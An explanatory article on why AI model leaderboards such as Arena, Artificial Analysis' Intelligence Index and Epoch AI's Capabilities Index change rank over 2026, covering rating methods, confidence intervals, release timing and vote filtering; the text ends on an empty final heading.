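# Why AI model leaderboards change from month to month

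## What AI leaderboards measure

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks artificial intelligence models by a score. Most of the models on the best-known leaderboards are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies release new models within weeks of each other. A frontier model is one whose measured performance is at or near the best at a given date. It stops being a frontier model when enough better models appear, even if it has not changed.

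In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led two leaderboards that work very differently. Arena ranks models by the votes of people who use its website. The Intelligence Index, published by the firm Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of several tests. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, recorded 1526 points for Carbon on Arena on 6 November. On the Index, Carbon had 60 points on 8 November, one more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

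By 17 November the two tables had different leaders. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 led the Index and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Carbon still had 60 points but was now third. It stayed first on Arena, with 1527 points in the week of 16–22 November, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon, an older Google model. These scores come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's tables by the Chinese technology site IT之家. IT之家 gives the same two scores for 23–29 November.

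### Scores and ranks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index, has 66 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer's text terminal. Each task comes with a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. Artificial Analysis runs every task three times, and the model's score is the share of attempts that pass. For benchmarks that take more judgement to mark, Artificial Analysis often has another language model grade the answers against a list of criteria.

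A model's score is its measured result, and its rank is its place among all the scores in the table, so its rank also depends on the other models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first on Arena with 1509 points in the week to 2 August 2026, as IT之家 reported at the time. In late November it was sixth, with 1504. It fell mainly because four newer models had come in above it. Even with 1509 points, it would have been fifth.

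When many models have nearly the same score, small changes can reorder them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked 24th on Arena with 1485 points in the week of 9–15 November. A week later it ranked 29th with 1482 points, and the week after that 27th with 1483. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from eighth to seventh in the last week of November while its score stayed at 1503, because the model just above it had dropped by one point.

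### Three ways to build a leaderboard

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, collects blind votes. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. Arena uses these votes to calculate a rating for each model. The difference between two ratings predicts how often users will prefer one model to the other. Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon predicts that users will prefer Carbon about 51 times in 100. Even its 45-point lead over the model ranked 30th at the end of November predicts only about 56 times in 100.

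Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out which models can appear on its leaderboard. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and usually more. The model must also be publicly available, for example as a download, through an app, or through an interface that other software can call. Arena makes an exception to the availability rule if the developer commits to a public release within two weeks. If the votes date from before the release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

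The resulting number measures preference. People may prefer an answer because it is correct, clearer or friendlier, and a vote does not separate these reasons. The number is also meaningful only within its own table. Arena keeps separate tables for general text, for building web pages and for agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), among others. In late November, Carbon ranked first on the text table with 1527 points and fourth on the web page table with 1769.

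Artificial Analysis calculates the Intelligence Index from test results rather than votes. It runs each model through nine benchmarks itself, using the same prompts and marking rules, and averages the results with fixed weights. The benchmarks fall into four categories that count equally: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The benchmarks include 91 office tasks from simulated business projects, 40 hard physics problems and 3,000 factual questions on which a wrong guess scores lower than an admission of ignorance. The suite is mostly text and in English, and Artificial Analysis reports results in other languages separately.

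The result is a number between 0 and 100, but it is not the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, because some of its components are not percentages. For instance, the office tasks produce a rating similar to Arena's, and Artificial Analysis converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2000. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon a rating of 1609 on these tasks. That converts to 0.55, which at a weight of 15% contributes about 8 of the 59 points Carbon had at the time.

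A model's score can also change while the model stays the same. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the Index on 27 October. The 59-point score dates from the next day. By 8 November both models had gained a point, probably because Artificial Analysis had regraded every model on the physics problems, the only change it lists for version 5.0.1.

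The third kind of leaderboard is a statistical scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside leaderboards or developers' reports. Epoch AI uses the results that overlap to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. Different models have taken different tests, so a plain average would overrate a model that had taken only easy ones. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI value.

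The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and there is no maximum, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Because Epoch AI fits all the data at once, a new result for one model can slightly shift the scores of others.

The ECI had yet another leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 in Lee's undated analysis for Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The order depended on the subject. Astra scored a record 170 on a version of the scale that uses only mathematics benchmarks, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164.

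### How certain a lead is

All these scores come from a limited number of votes or test questions, and a different sample would have given slightly different scores. A confidence interval shows how large this variation could be by giving a range of values for the true score that are compatible with the data at a stated level, often 95%.

Suppose 100 people compare two models and 55 prefer the first. Another 100 people might have split 48 to 52. The 95% confidence interval for the true share who prefer the first model runs from about 45% to 65%. (If someone repeated the vote many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.) Because the interval includes 50%, the vote doesn't show which model people like better. If 10,000 people had voted and 55% had preferred the first model, the interval would run only from about 54% to 56%, and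 that model would clearly be ahead.

Arena's ratings come with such intervals. In the week of 16–22 November, Carbon had 1527 points, plus or minus 10, from 4,262 votes, and Argon had 1520, plus or minus 5, from 27,193 votes. Carbon's true rating could plausibly be anywhere from 1517 to 1537, and Argon's from 1515 to 1525. Most of Argon's range falls within Carbon's, so the votes are compatible with Argon being the better-liked model. IT之家 counts gaps within the margin of error as ties, and a week earlier, when the scores were 1526 and 1522, it described the two models as joint first.

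Some leads are much clearer. On Arena's table for agents, which uses a percentage instead of a rating, Claude Fable 5.2 led in late November with 27.4%, plus or minus 3 points. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 19.1%, plus or minus 2.1. The bottom of the first range is about 3 points above the top of the second. On the Intelligence Index, rounding makes narrow leads even less certain. Published scores are whole numbers, so the gap between 60 and 59 could be almost two points or almost zero.

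A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in the sample. It would be just as narrow if a benchmark's answer key contained errors or if voters rewarded style over accuracy.

### The standings in November 2026

The table shows the top two places on each leaderboard on the dates when both are known, starting with the launch of version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score is calculated from its reported 5-point gain over GPT-6 Astra.

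| Leaderboard | Date (2026) | First | Second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5.0 | 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index v5.0 | 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index v5.0.1 | 8 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60 | Claude Opus 5.5, 59 | Souissi |
| Intelligence Index v5.0.1 | 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra, about 62 | Artificial Analysis |
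| Arena, text | 9–15 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1526 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1522 | IT之家 |
| Arena, text | 16–22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 ±10 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1520 ±5 | IT之家 |
| Arena, text | 23–29 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 ±10 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1520 ±5 | IT之家 |
| ECI | undated | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | Claude Fable 5.1, 164 | Lee |

The leaderboards disagree far more below first place. In early November, GPT-6 Astra was third on the Intelligence Index and 36th on Arena, while Meta's Muse Wonder was eighth on the Index and third on Arena. Souissi concludes that OpenAI's models do better in standardised tests than in human preferences. That is probably right, but the leaderboards sometimes run a model at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting users can choose that controls how much computation the model spends before it answers. Leaderboards list each model with its setting.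 Claude Opus 5.5, for example, ran at "max" on the Index and at "high" on Arena's text table. But Claude Fable 5.2 ran at "max" on both, and in late November it was first on the Index and eighth on Arena.

First place can change because a developer releases a better model or because votes and test results vary by chance. It can also depend on a test's settings, on which versions developers submit and what they tune them for, and on revisions to the tests.

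## How often the leading model changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. No model since then has led for even a third of that time. Epoch AI counted 17 more leaders up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. These were the longest leads:

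| Model | Company | Reached first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

### How Epoch AI counts

Epoch AI lists each model that scored higher than every model released before it. A model's lead duration is the number of days from its release to the release of the next model on the list. The index covered 168 models in June 2026, and about one in ten of them had ever led. The list starts with GPT-4 because Epoch AI has too little data on earlier models. One of those models may also have had a long lead, though Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely.

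The count uses current scores for the whole period, so it can differ from what people saw on the leaderboard at the time, and it can change as new results shift the scores. These shifts rarely reorder the models much, but they can change which of two models ranks higher when their scores are close. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 points to 161.00. In the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September, Fable 5 had 162.48 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.71. On those scores, Fable 5 took first place on 9 June, the day Anthropic released it, and GPT-5.5 Pro's lead ended after 47 days.

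The September data also lists 17 leaders after GPT-4. Fable 5 is new, so an earlier leader has probably dropped off the list. The median of the 16 completed leads is 48 days, matching the June count. The September data puts the release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro six days later, which extends o1's lead from 98 days to 104.

Fable 5 had led for 84 days by 1 September, and its lead probably ended that week. Lee's later analysis for Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra higher scores than Fable 5, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists Fable 5.1 from 2 September. A lead of about 84 days would be one of the longest since GPT-4's.

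Epoch AI also counts every higher score as a change of leader, however small the difference. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by the same amount. Epoch AI says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The table below shows how the September results change if a new leader must beat the previous one by a minimum margin, which is a simpler rule than a significance test.

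| Minimum gain | Changes of model since GPT-4 | Median completed lead after GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 7 weeks |
| 1 point | 13 | 7.5 weeks |
| 2 points | 9 | 14 weeks |

Requiring a new leader to be at least one point ahead hardly affects the median, but it does change the latest lead. Fable 5 would not have replaced GPT-5.5 Pro, which would still have been first on 1 September, 131 days after its release.

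### Changes of company

The company in first place changes about half as often as the model does. In the September data, the leading model changed 17 times, and the company changed in nine of those cases. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced one of its own models.

| Company in first place | From | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
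| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
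| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | at least 84 | Claude Fable 5 |

Between the releases of GPT-4 and Fable 5, an OpenAI model was first on 1,020 of 1,183 days, or 86% of the time. After GPT-4's lead ended, companies held first place for a median of 78 days at a time. OpenAI's last three leads each lasted about six or seven months, while Google's two lasted 16 and 23 days.

The number of model changes also depends on what counts as a separate model. Five of the 17 leaders are OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer. Without them, the leading model would have changed 15 times, because the standard versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would have taken first place on the same dates. The leading company would still have changed nine times.

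### How small the leads are

Since September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. That is about 1.9 points every seven weeks. The median new leader beat the previous one by a similar amount, 2.0 points.

The uncertainty in each score is larger than seven weeks of progress. In the June data, GPT-5.5 Pro has a range of 158.4 to 170.3 and Fable 5 has 158.2 to 169.2. Each range is about six times as wide as that progress, and the two scores were 0.29 points apart. The 90% intervals in the September data are narrower, at about 6 points, but they still overlap almost completely.

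The new leader's interval was entirely above the old leader's in only two of the 17 changes. In those two, o1-mini scored 6.6 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 scored 6.0 points higher than o1-mini. Both new leaders were early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

The order in the other 15 cases was not necessarily a coin toss, because the gap between two models' scores can be much more certain than either score. This happens when the scores share the same errors. For example, if Epoch AI has underestimated the difficulty of a mathematics benchmark on which both models did well, both scores will be too low, but the gap between them may be about right.

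How much more certain depends on the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If each score has an interval of ±3 points, the interval for the gap is ±3 × √(2 × (1 − correlation)):

| Correlation between the errors | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | ±4.2 points |
| 0.5 | ±3.0 points |
| 0.8 | ±1.9 points |
| 0.95 | ±0.9 points |

So a typical lead of 1.9 points would be clear only if the correlation were above about 0.8. Fable 5's lead of 0.77 points in September would need a correlation of about 0.97.

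The changes between June and September suggest that much of the error differs from model to model. GPT-5.5 Pro gained 0.4 points and Fable 5 gained 1.5, while Claude Opus 4.8 lost 0.5 and Meta's Muse Spark lost 2.0. Some of these changes may come from new test results for individual models. Still, the update changed the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 by 1.1 points, more than half of a typical lead.

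Epoch AI calculates the intervals by resampling its data and refitting the scores 500 times. A more direct check would be to count the fits in which Fable 5 scores higher than GPT-5.5 Pro. Unlike the separate intervals for each model, this count would take shared errors into account.

### Arena from August to November 2026

Arena's text leaderboard had four leaders between August and November. The dates come from weekly reports and from Arena's changelog, so some are approximate.

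| Model | Company | In first place (2026) | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | early July or before, to 25 September | at least 11 weeks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 25 to 30 September | 5 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 30 September to about the start of November | 4 to 5 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | about the start of November to at least 29 November | at least 3 weeks |

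The leading model changed three times in about six weeks, but the leading company changed only once. First place had probably not changed during the summer before that. IT之家 reported that Fable 5 was first in the weeks ending 12 July, 2 August and 6 September.

杨 (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that Claude Opus 5.5 then took first place with 1509 points and Argon passed it four days later with 1525. In the changelog, the two models are five days apart. 杨 dates Carbon's arrival to 29 October, and Souissi found it in first place on 6 November.

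Fable 5's long lead was also narrow. It was 1 point ahead in the July week, 4 points ahead in early August and 2 points ahead in early September, each time within the margin of error. Argon led by 18 points in mid-October, according to *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026), but kept first place for less than half as long as Fable 5. Even a narrow lead can last for months if no company releases a better model. Argon's wide lead ended when Google, which also made Argon, released one.

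Arena's web development table is a more extreme example. IT之家 reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entered the table in early September with 1797 points, 109 more than the previous leader, Claude Opus 5. By mid-November, according to the same site, Astra was fifth with 1764 points and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1838.

First place can also change without a new model. On Arena's coding table, Claude Opus 4.7 replaced Fable 5 in the week ending 12 July. Fable 5 was back in front by 2 August, with 1553 points to 1552. By 6 September, Opus 4.7 was tied for first with Claude Opus 4.6 at 1552, while Fable 5 had 1551. All three models had been public since at least June, so these changes of leader are almost no evidence of progress.

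Arena and Epoch AI also date the start of a lead differently. A lead on the ECI starts on the day the model is released, even if the test results arrive later. A lead on Arena starts when Arena lists the model. Arena listed Fable 5 one day after its release, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and Arena didn't add it to the text table until 31 July.

### A simple model of releases

Release schedules could produce leads of about seven weeks, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that four companies each release a major model every four months, and that 60% of these models take first place. There are then 12 releases and 7.2 changes of leader a year, so a lead lasts 51 days on average.

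| Each company releases a model | Releases a year | Share that take first place | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| every four months | 12 | 60% | 7.2 weeks |
| every three months | 16 | 60% | 5.4 weeks |
| every two months | 24 | 60% | 3.6 weeks |
| every two months | 24 | 30% | 7.2 weeks |

More frequent releases shorten the time a model stays in first place only if the new models are good enough to take the lead. This can happen even if models aren't improving any faster. For example, if the best score rises by 14 points a year and the leader changes 7.2 times, each change raises the best score by an average of 1.9 points. If the leader changed 14.4 times a year and the best score rose at the same rate, the average gain would be about 1 point.

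A larger jump should produce a longer lead. If a new model is 5 points ahead and competitors improve by 14 points a year, they will need about 19 weeks to catch up. The two largest jumps in Epoch AI's data, by o1-mini and o1, did produce the longest leads after GPT-4's. Among the other 14 completed leads, however, the size of the jump has no clear relation to the length of the lead. Gemini 3 Pro gained 2.8 points and led for 23 days, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 1.2 points and led for 84. For smaller jumps, the timing of the next major release seems to matter more.

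It was easy to choose invented numbers that gave the right average, so the match is not evidence for the model. The spread of lead lengths is a better test. If the 12 releases came exactly one month apart, 60% of leads would last one month, 24% would last two, and about one in 16 would last more than three. In Epoch AI's September data, two of the 16 completed leads lasted more than three months, which is close enough to the prediction. But the median lead was 48 days, much longer than the model's one month, so real leads cluster around the average more than the model predicts.

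### The releases of July 2026

In July 2026, four companies released new models within eight days, but none took first place on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Claude Fable 5 stayed first, as it had been since 9 June. If each release had had an independent 60% chance of taking first place, the chance of all four failing would have been less than 3%.

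On the version of the Index in use at the time, Fable 5 had 60 points, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 59, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 57, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 had 54 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had 51. Only GPT-5.6 Sol came close to taking the lead. The weakest part of the simple model is therefore its use of a single probability for all companies, because a release from a company several points behind adds to the number of launches but is unlikely to change the leader.

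The ECI gives the same result over a longer period. Epoch AI's September data includes 17 models from July and August, one of the busiest periods for releases, and none scored higher than Fable 5. The closest was Claude Opus 5, with 161.6 points. Fable 5's lead was one of the longest since GPT-4's.

The July releases brought the leading models closer together. Fable 5's lead on the Index shrank from four points to one, and the top three models now came from three different companies. The number of companies with a model above 50 points rose from two in early June to six by 17 July. Artificial Analysis notes that for most of the period since late 2022, one or two companies at a time had been at the top of the Index.

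### How close the companies are

If several companies have models of nearly equal strength, almost any major release can take first place. The ECI data only partly supports the idea that the companies have converged in this way. The table compares each leading company's best model on two dates a year apart, using the September 2026 scores.

| Place among companies | 1 September 2025 | Points behind | 1 September 2026 | Points behind |
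|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | – | Anthropic | – |
| 2 | xAI | 3.1 | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| 3 | Google | 4.2 | Moonshot | 5.2 |
| 4 | Alibaba | 5.2 | Google | 5.4 |
| 5 | Anthropic | 5.6 | Alibaba | 6.1 |

In 2026, the top two companies were much closer together than a year earlier, but the third was further behind. At a rate of 14 points a year, a gap of 5.2 points is more than four months of progress.

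Such gaps change quickly because the companies release their models at different times. On 1 September 2026, Google looked far behind because it had not released a large model since Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and its score came from the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash. A month later, Argon took first place on Arena, and on 28 October Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic was fifth among the companies in September 2025 and first a year later.

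The gap in Arena scores between first and tenth place narrowed from 21 points in the week ending 2 August to 15 in the week ending 6 September, then widened to 29 in the week ending 15 November. It widened mainly because Google's two new models had pulled ahead of the rest.

Arena also publishes a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst rank that a model's confidence interval allows. In mid-November, Carbon and Argon each had a spread from first to third. Meta's Muse Wonder, 15 points behind Carbon, had a spread from first to eighth, so based on the votes, any of the three could have been the true leader.

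## Ratings built from head-to-head votes

On Arena, a user types a question or instruction, called a prompt, and two randomly chosen, anonymous models answer it. After reading the answers side by side, the user can pick one, call it a tie or mark both as bad. Arena calls each comparison a battle.

Arena discards some votes before calculating ratings. Votes are supposed to be blind, so Arena uses a language model to find conversations in which the user tried to learn which model wrote an answer, for example by asking for its name. Arena put these at less than 4% of all votes in July 2025. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from users who seem to choose arbitrarily. Other filters remove image requests from the text table, and the rare battles in which a model faced itself.

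Filters can also remove votes that Arena has already counted. This probably explains why Carbon's total, as reported by IT之家, fell from 4,262 votes to 4,255 in the last week of November. Argon gained about 1,700 votes in the same week. Carbon stayed in the lead, but its score became no more certain because it had no net gain in votes.

### From votes to a rating

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this method of ranking from paired comparisons in 1952. On Arena's scale, the formula that turns the gap between two ratings into a predicted share of wins is:

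P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

Carbon led Argon by 7 points in late November. Since 10^(−7/400) is 0.961, Carbon should win 1/1.961 of their battles, or 51.0%. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| Gap in points | Predicted share of wins for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 7 (Carbon over Argon, late November) | 51.0% |
| 18 (Argon's lead in mid-October) | 52.6% |
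| 29 (first place over tenth, mid-November) | 54.2% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The formula has no place for ties, so Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). If 30% of the battles between Carbon and Argon were ties, a 7-point lead would still mean that Carbon won only 51.4% of the rest.

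Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every rating wouldn't change any predictions. Arena therefore needs a fixed point, and Huang and colleagues report that it fixed the score of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which uses the same formula, notes that ratings from separate fits can't simply be subtracted from each other.

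Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 battles, and B beats model C in 60 of 100. Each result corresponds to a gap of 70 points, so A should be 141 points above C and beat it 69% of the time. If A also beats C in only 60 of 100, no three ratings can match all three results. The fitted ratings are the ones that make the actual votes most probable, which puts A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C. These ratings predict 57 wins for A over B, 57 for B over C and 63 for A over C, compared with the 60 observed in each pairing.

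Real votes show a similar misfit. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings implied, and votes between models from the same company 1.12 times. Their explanation is that two near-copies give similar answers, so users judge them on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order, so it matters most to someone who wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Even if a factor of 1.37 applied to Carbon and Argon, Carbon's predicted share of wins would rise only from 51.0% to 51.4%.

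Arena originally used Elo ratings, the system chess federations use. Elo ratings change after every game, so the order of the games affects the result and recent games count for more. That is useful for chess players, who improve or decline, but less so for a model that stays the same. Arena later switched to a Bradley–Terry fit, which uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that the switch had made the ratings much more stable and the confidence intervals more precise.

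Arena originally calculated the intervals by resampling the votes many times and refitting the ratings. In July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives almost the same intervals with far less computation. For a model with n votes against equally strong opponents, the 95% interval is roughly ±680/√n points, so halving it takes four times as many votes. This approximation gives ±10.4 for Carbon's 4,262 votes, close to the ±10 that Arena published.

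### Which models could be first

Arena publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a model's place when Arena sorts the scores, and no two models share one. The other is the rank spread, whose two ends come from the confidence intervals:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

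The table applies this rule to the top five models in IT之家's report of 3 August 2026. "Thinking" marks versions that reason before they answer. The ranks come from rounded scores.

| Model | Score | Range | Best rank | Worst rank | Points behind Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1509 ± 6 | 1503–1515 | 1 | 4 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1505 ± 4 | 1501–1509 | 1 | 4 | 4 ± 7.2 |
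| Claude Opus 4.7 (thinking) | 1502 ± 4 | 1498–1506 | 1 | 6 | 7 ± 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1497 ± 4 | 1493–1501 | 2 | 11 or lower | 12 ± 7.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1496 ± 10 | 1486–1506 | 1 | 13 or lower | 13 ± 11.7 |

Any of the top three models could have been first. Fable 5's rating range had the highest lower end, at 1503, and the range for Opus 4.7 (thinking) extended above that, to 1506. Opus 4.6 without thinking could not have been first, because its range ended at 1501.

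Qwen3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored lower than Opus 4.6, yet by this rule it could have been first. It had only 3,327 votes, so its interval was wide enough to overlap with Fable 5's.

A direct test uses the gap between two models' scores instead of their separate intervals. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the interval for the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 (thinking) is ±√(6² + 4²), or ±7.2 points. The rank spread requires a gap of 10 points, the sum of the two intervals, to separate the models. A smaller gap is enough for the direct test because both scores are unlikely to be off by their full margins in opposite directions at once.

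Here the test and the rank spread agree on the top three, but only narrowly. Opus 4.7 (thinking) was 7 points behind and the margin was 7.2, so rounding could have decided the result. They disagree on Qwen3.8 Max, which was 13 points behind, above the test's threshold of 11.7 but below the rank spread's threshold of 16. The direct test was probably right. Five weeks later, IT之家 listed Qwen3.8 Max in 22nd place with 1480 points.

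The direct test can find too many false differences when it is used on a whole table. If 45 models were equally good, a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly separate each one from about two of its 44 rivals. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) applied direct tests to 45 models from a public set of Arena votes and required stronger evidence to account for the number of comparisons. The resulting ranges matched Arena's rank spreads for about half the models, including all of the top ten, and were wider for nearly all the others. GPT-4.1, for example, ranked between 10th and 19th by Arena's rule and between 9th and 20th by the paper's method. Arena's rule is therefore too strict for comparing a single pair of models, but it gives spreads that are slightly too narrow for many models in a full table.

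Arena's rank column used to show what is now a model's best rank, so several models could tie for first place. Under that rule, Fable 5, the two thinking versions of Opus and Qwen3.8 Max would all have ranked first in August 2026. The column now shows raw ranks, so there is always a single leader, and a one-point change can be enough to replace it.

### Why ranks move while models stay the same

New votes are the most common reason a leaderboard changes. Fable 5 had 1509 points from 17,799 votes in early August, 1507 from 27,189 in early September, and 1504 from 45,315 in the week of 16–22 November, according to IT之家. Each battle changes the ratings of both models and, very slightly, those of every model they have faced. When a new model joins the table, its results against existing models are also new evidence of how strong those models are. For the same reason, Arena still counts battles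 against models it has retired.

Ratings also depend on what people ask. Suppose a model scores 1540 on programming prompts and 1490 on all others. If programming rose from 20% to 30% of prompts, the model's overall rating would rise by about 5 points, which would often be enough for first place.

People may prefer an answer because it is longer or has neater formatting. Arena's **style control** separates this effect from the rest of the answer's quality by adding terms for style differences to the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose users choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A model that always writes the longer answer would then have an ordinary rating 35 points too high. Style control attributes those points to length and leaves them out of the model's rating.

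Style control can also overcorrect. A longer answer sometimes contains more useful information, and an adjustment for length can't distinguish that from padding. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena found that it was different for models that search the web, and went back to ratings without style control on that leaderboard while it studied the question.

**Repeated prompts.** Many users send the same prompts, such as a greeting or a well-known riddle. If Arena counted every vote on these prompts, a few of them could have a large influence on the ratings. On 14 July 2025, Arena improved its system for removing repeats. The system keeps only a limited number of votes for each of the most common 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

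New models have fewer votes than old ones, and retired models can't get more votes. Since 23 July 2025, Arena has reweighted battles so that each one counts for less the more common its type of match-up is, to keep the most common match-ups from dominating the ratings.

Suppose that A and C, two of the three invented models, had fought 1,000 battles instead of 100, with A again winning 60%. The fit would give that result more weight, and A's lead over C would shrink from 94 points to 74, even though no model had become better or worse against any opponent. Weighting the three pairs equally would restore the 94-point lead.

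The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study that found a similar problem in the same month. Bradley–Terry ratings were accurate only when all models had similar numbers of comparisons, and otherwise a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven. Reweighting reduces the imbalance, but it can't supply the missing votes. It also makes the scores less certain, because a few battles carry more weight. Arena's intervals widened, and more of them overlapped.

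Arena also lets users chat directly with a model of their choice. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and on 12 May it started counting the resulting votes. It planned to add the votes from March to May gradually over the following month, so votes up to about three months old could change the scores.

The main benefit was more votes, which narrowed the intervals around the ratings. But these votes came from a different mix of prompts, with more long and difficult requests, more programming, and more context from earlier in the conversation. They also included no ties, because Arena uses only battles in which the user picked a winner.

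Arena found two biases in the new votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. The position bias mostly cancels out if every model appears on the left equally often. The company bias is more serious for the ranking because it would keep helping companies whose models people already choose for direct chats.

Arena corrected for both in the same way as for style, by adding a term for each. Its changelog does not give the size of either bias. If, for example, a model from the same company won 53% of battles against an equally good rival, the bias would be worth 21 points, three times Carbon's lead over Argon.

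Arena continues to make smaller corrections. In January 2026, it began applying its filters more consistently, which changed the rankings very little, although models with few votes could move more. On 12 July, it recalculated Fable 5's scores on four tables, but not the text table, using only votes since 1 July. Most of these changes probably improved the ratings. But when two models are a few points apart, even a small improvement in method can swap their ranks, and a reader who sees only the ranks can't tell whether the method changed or the models' abilities did.

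### How few votes can change the leader

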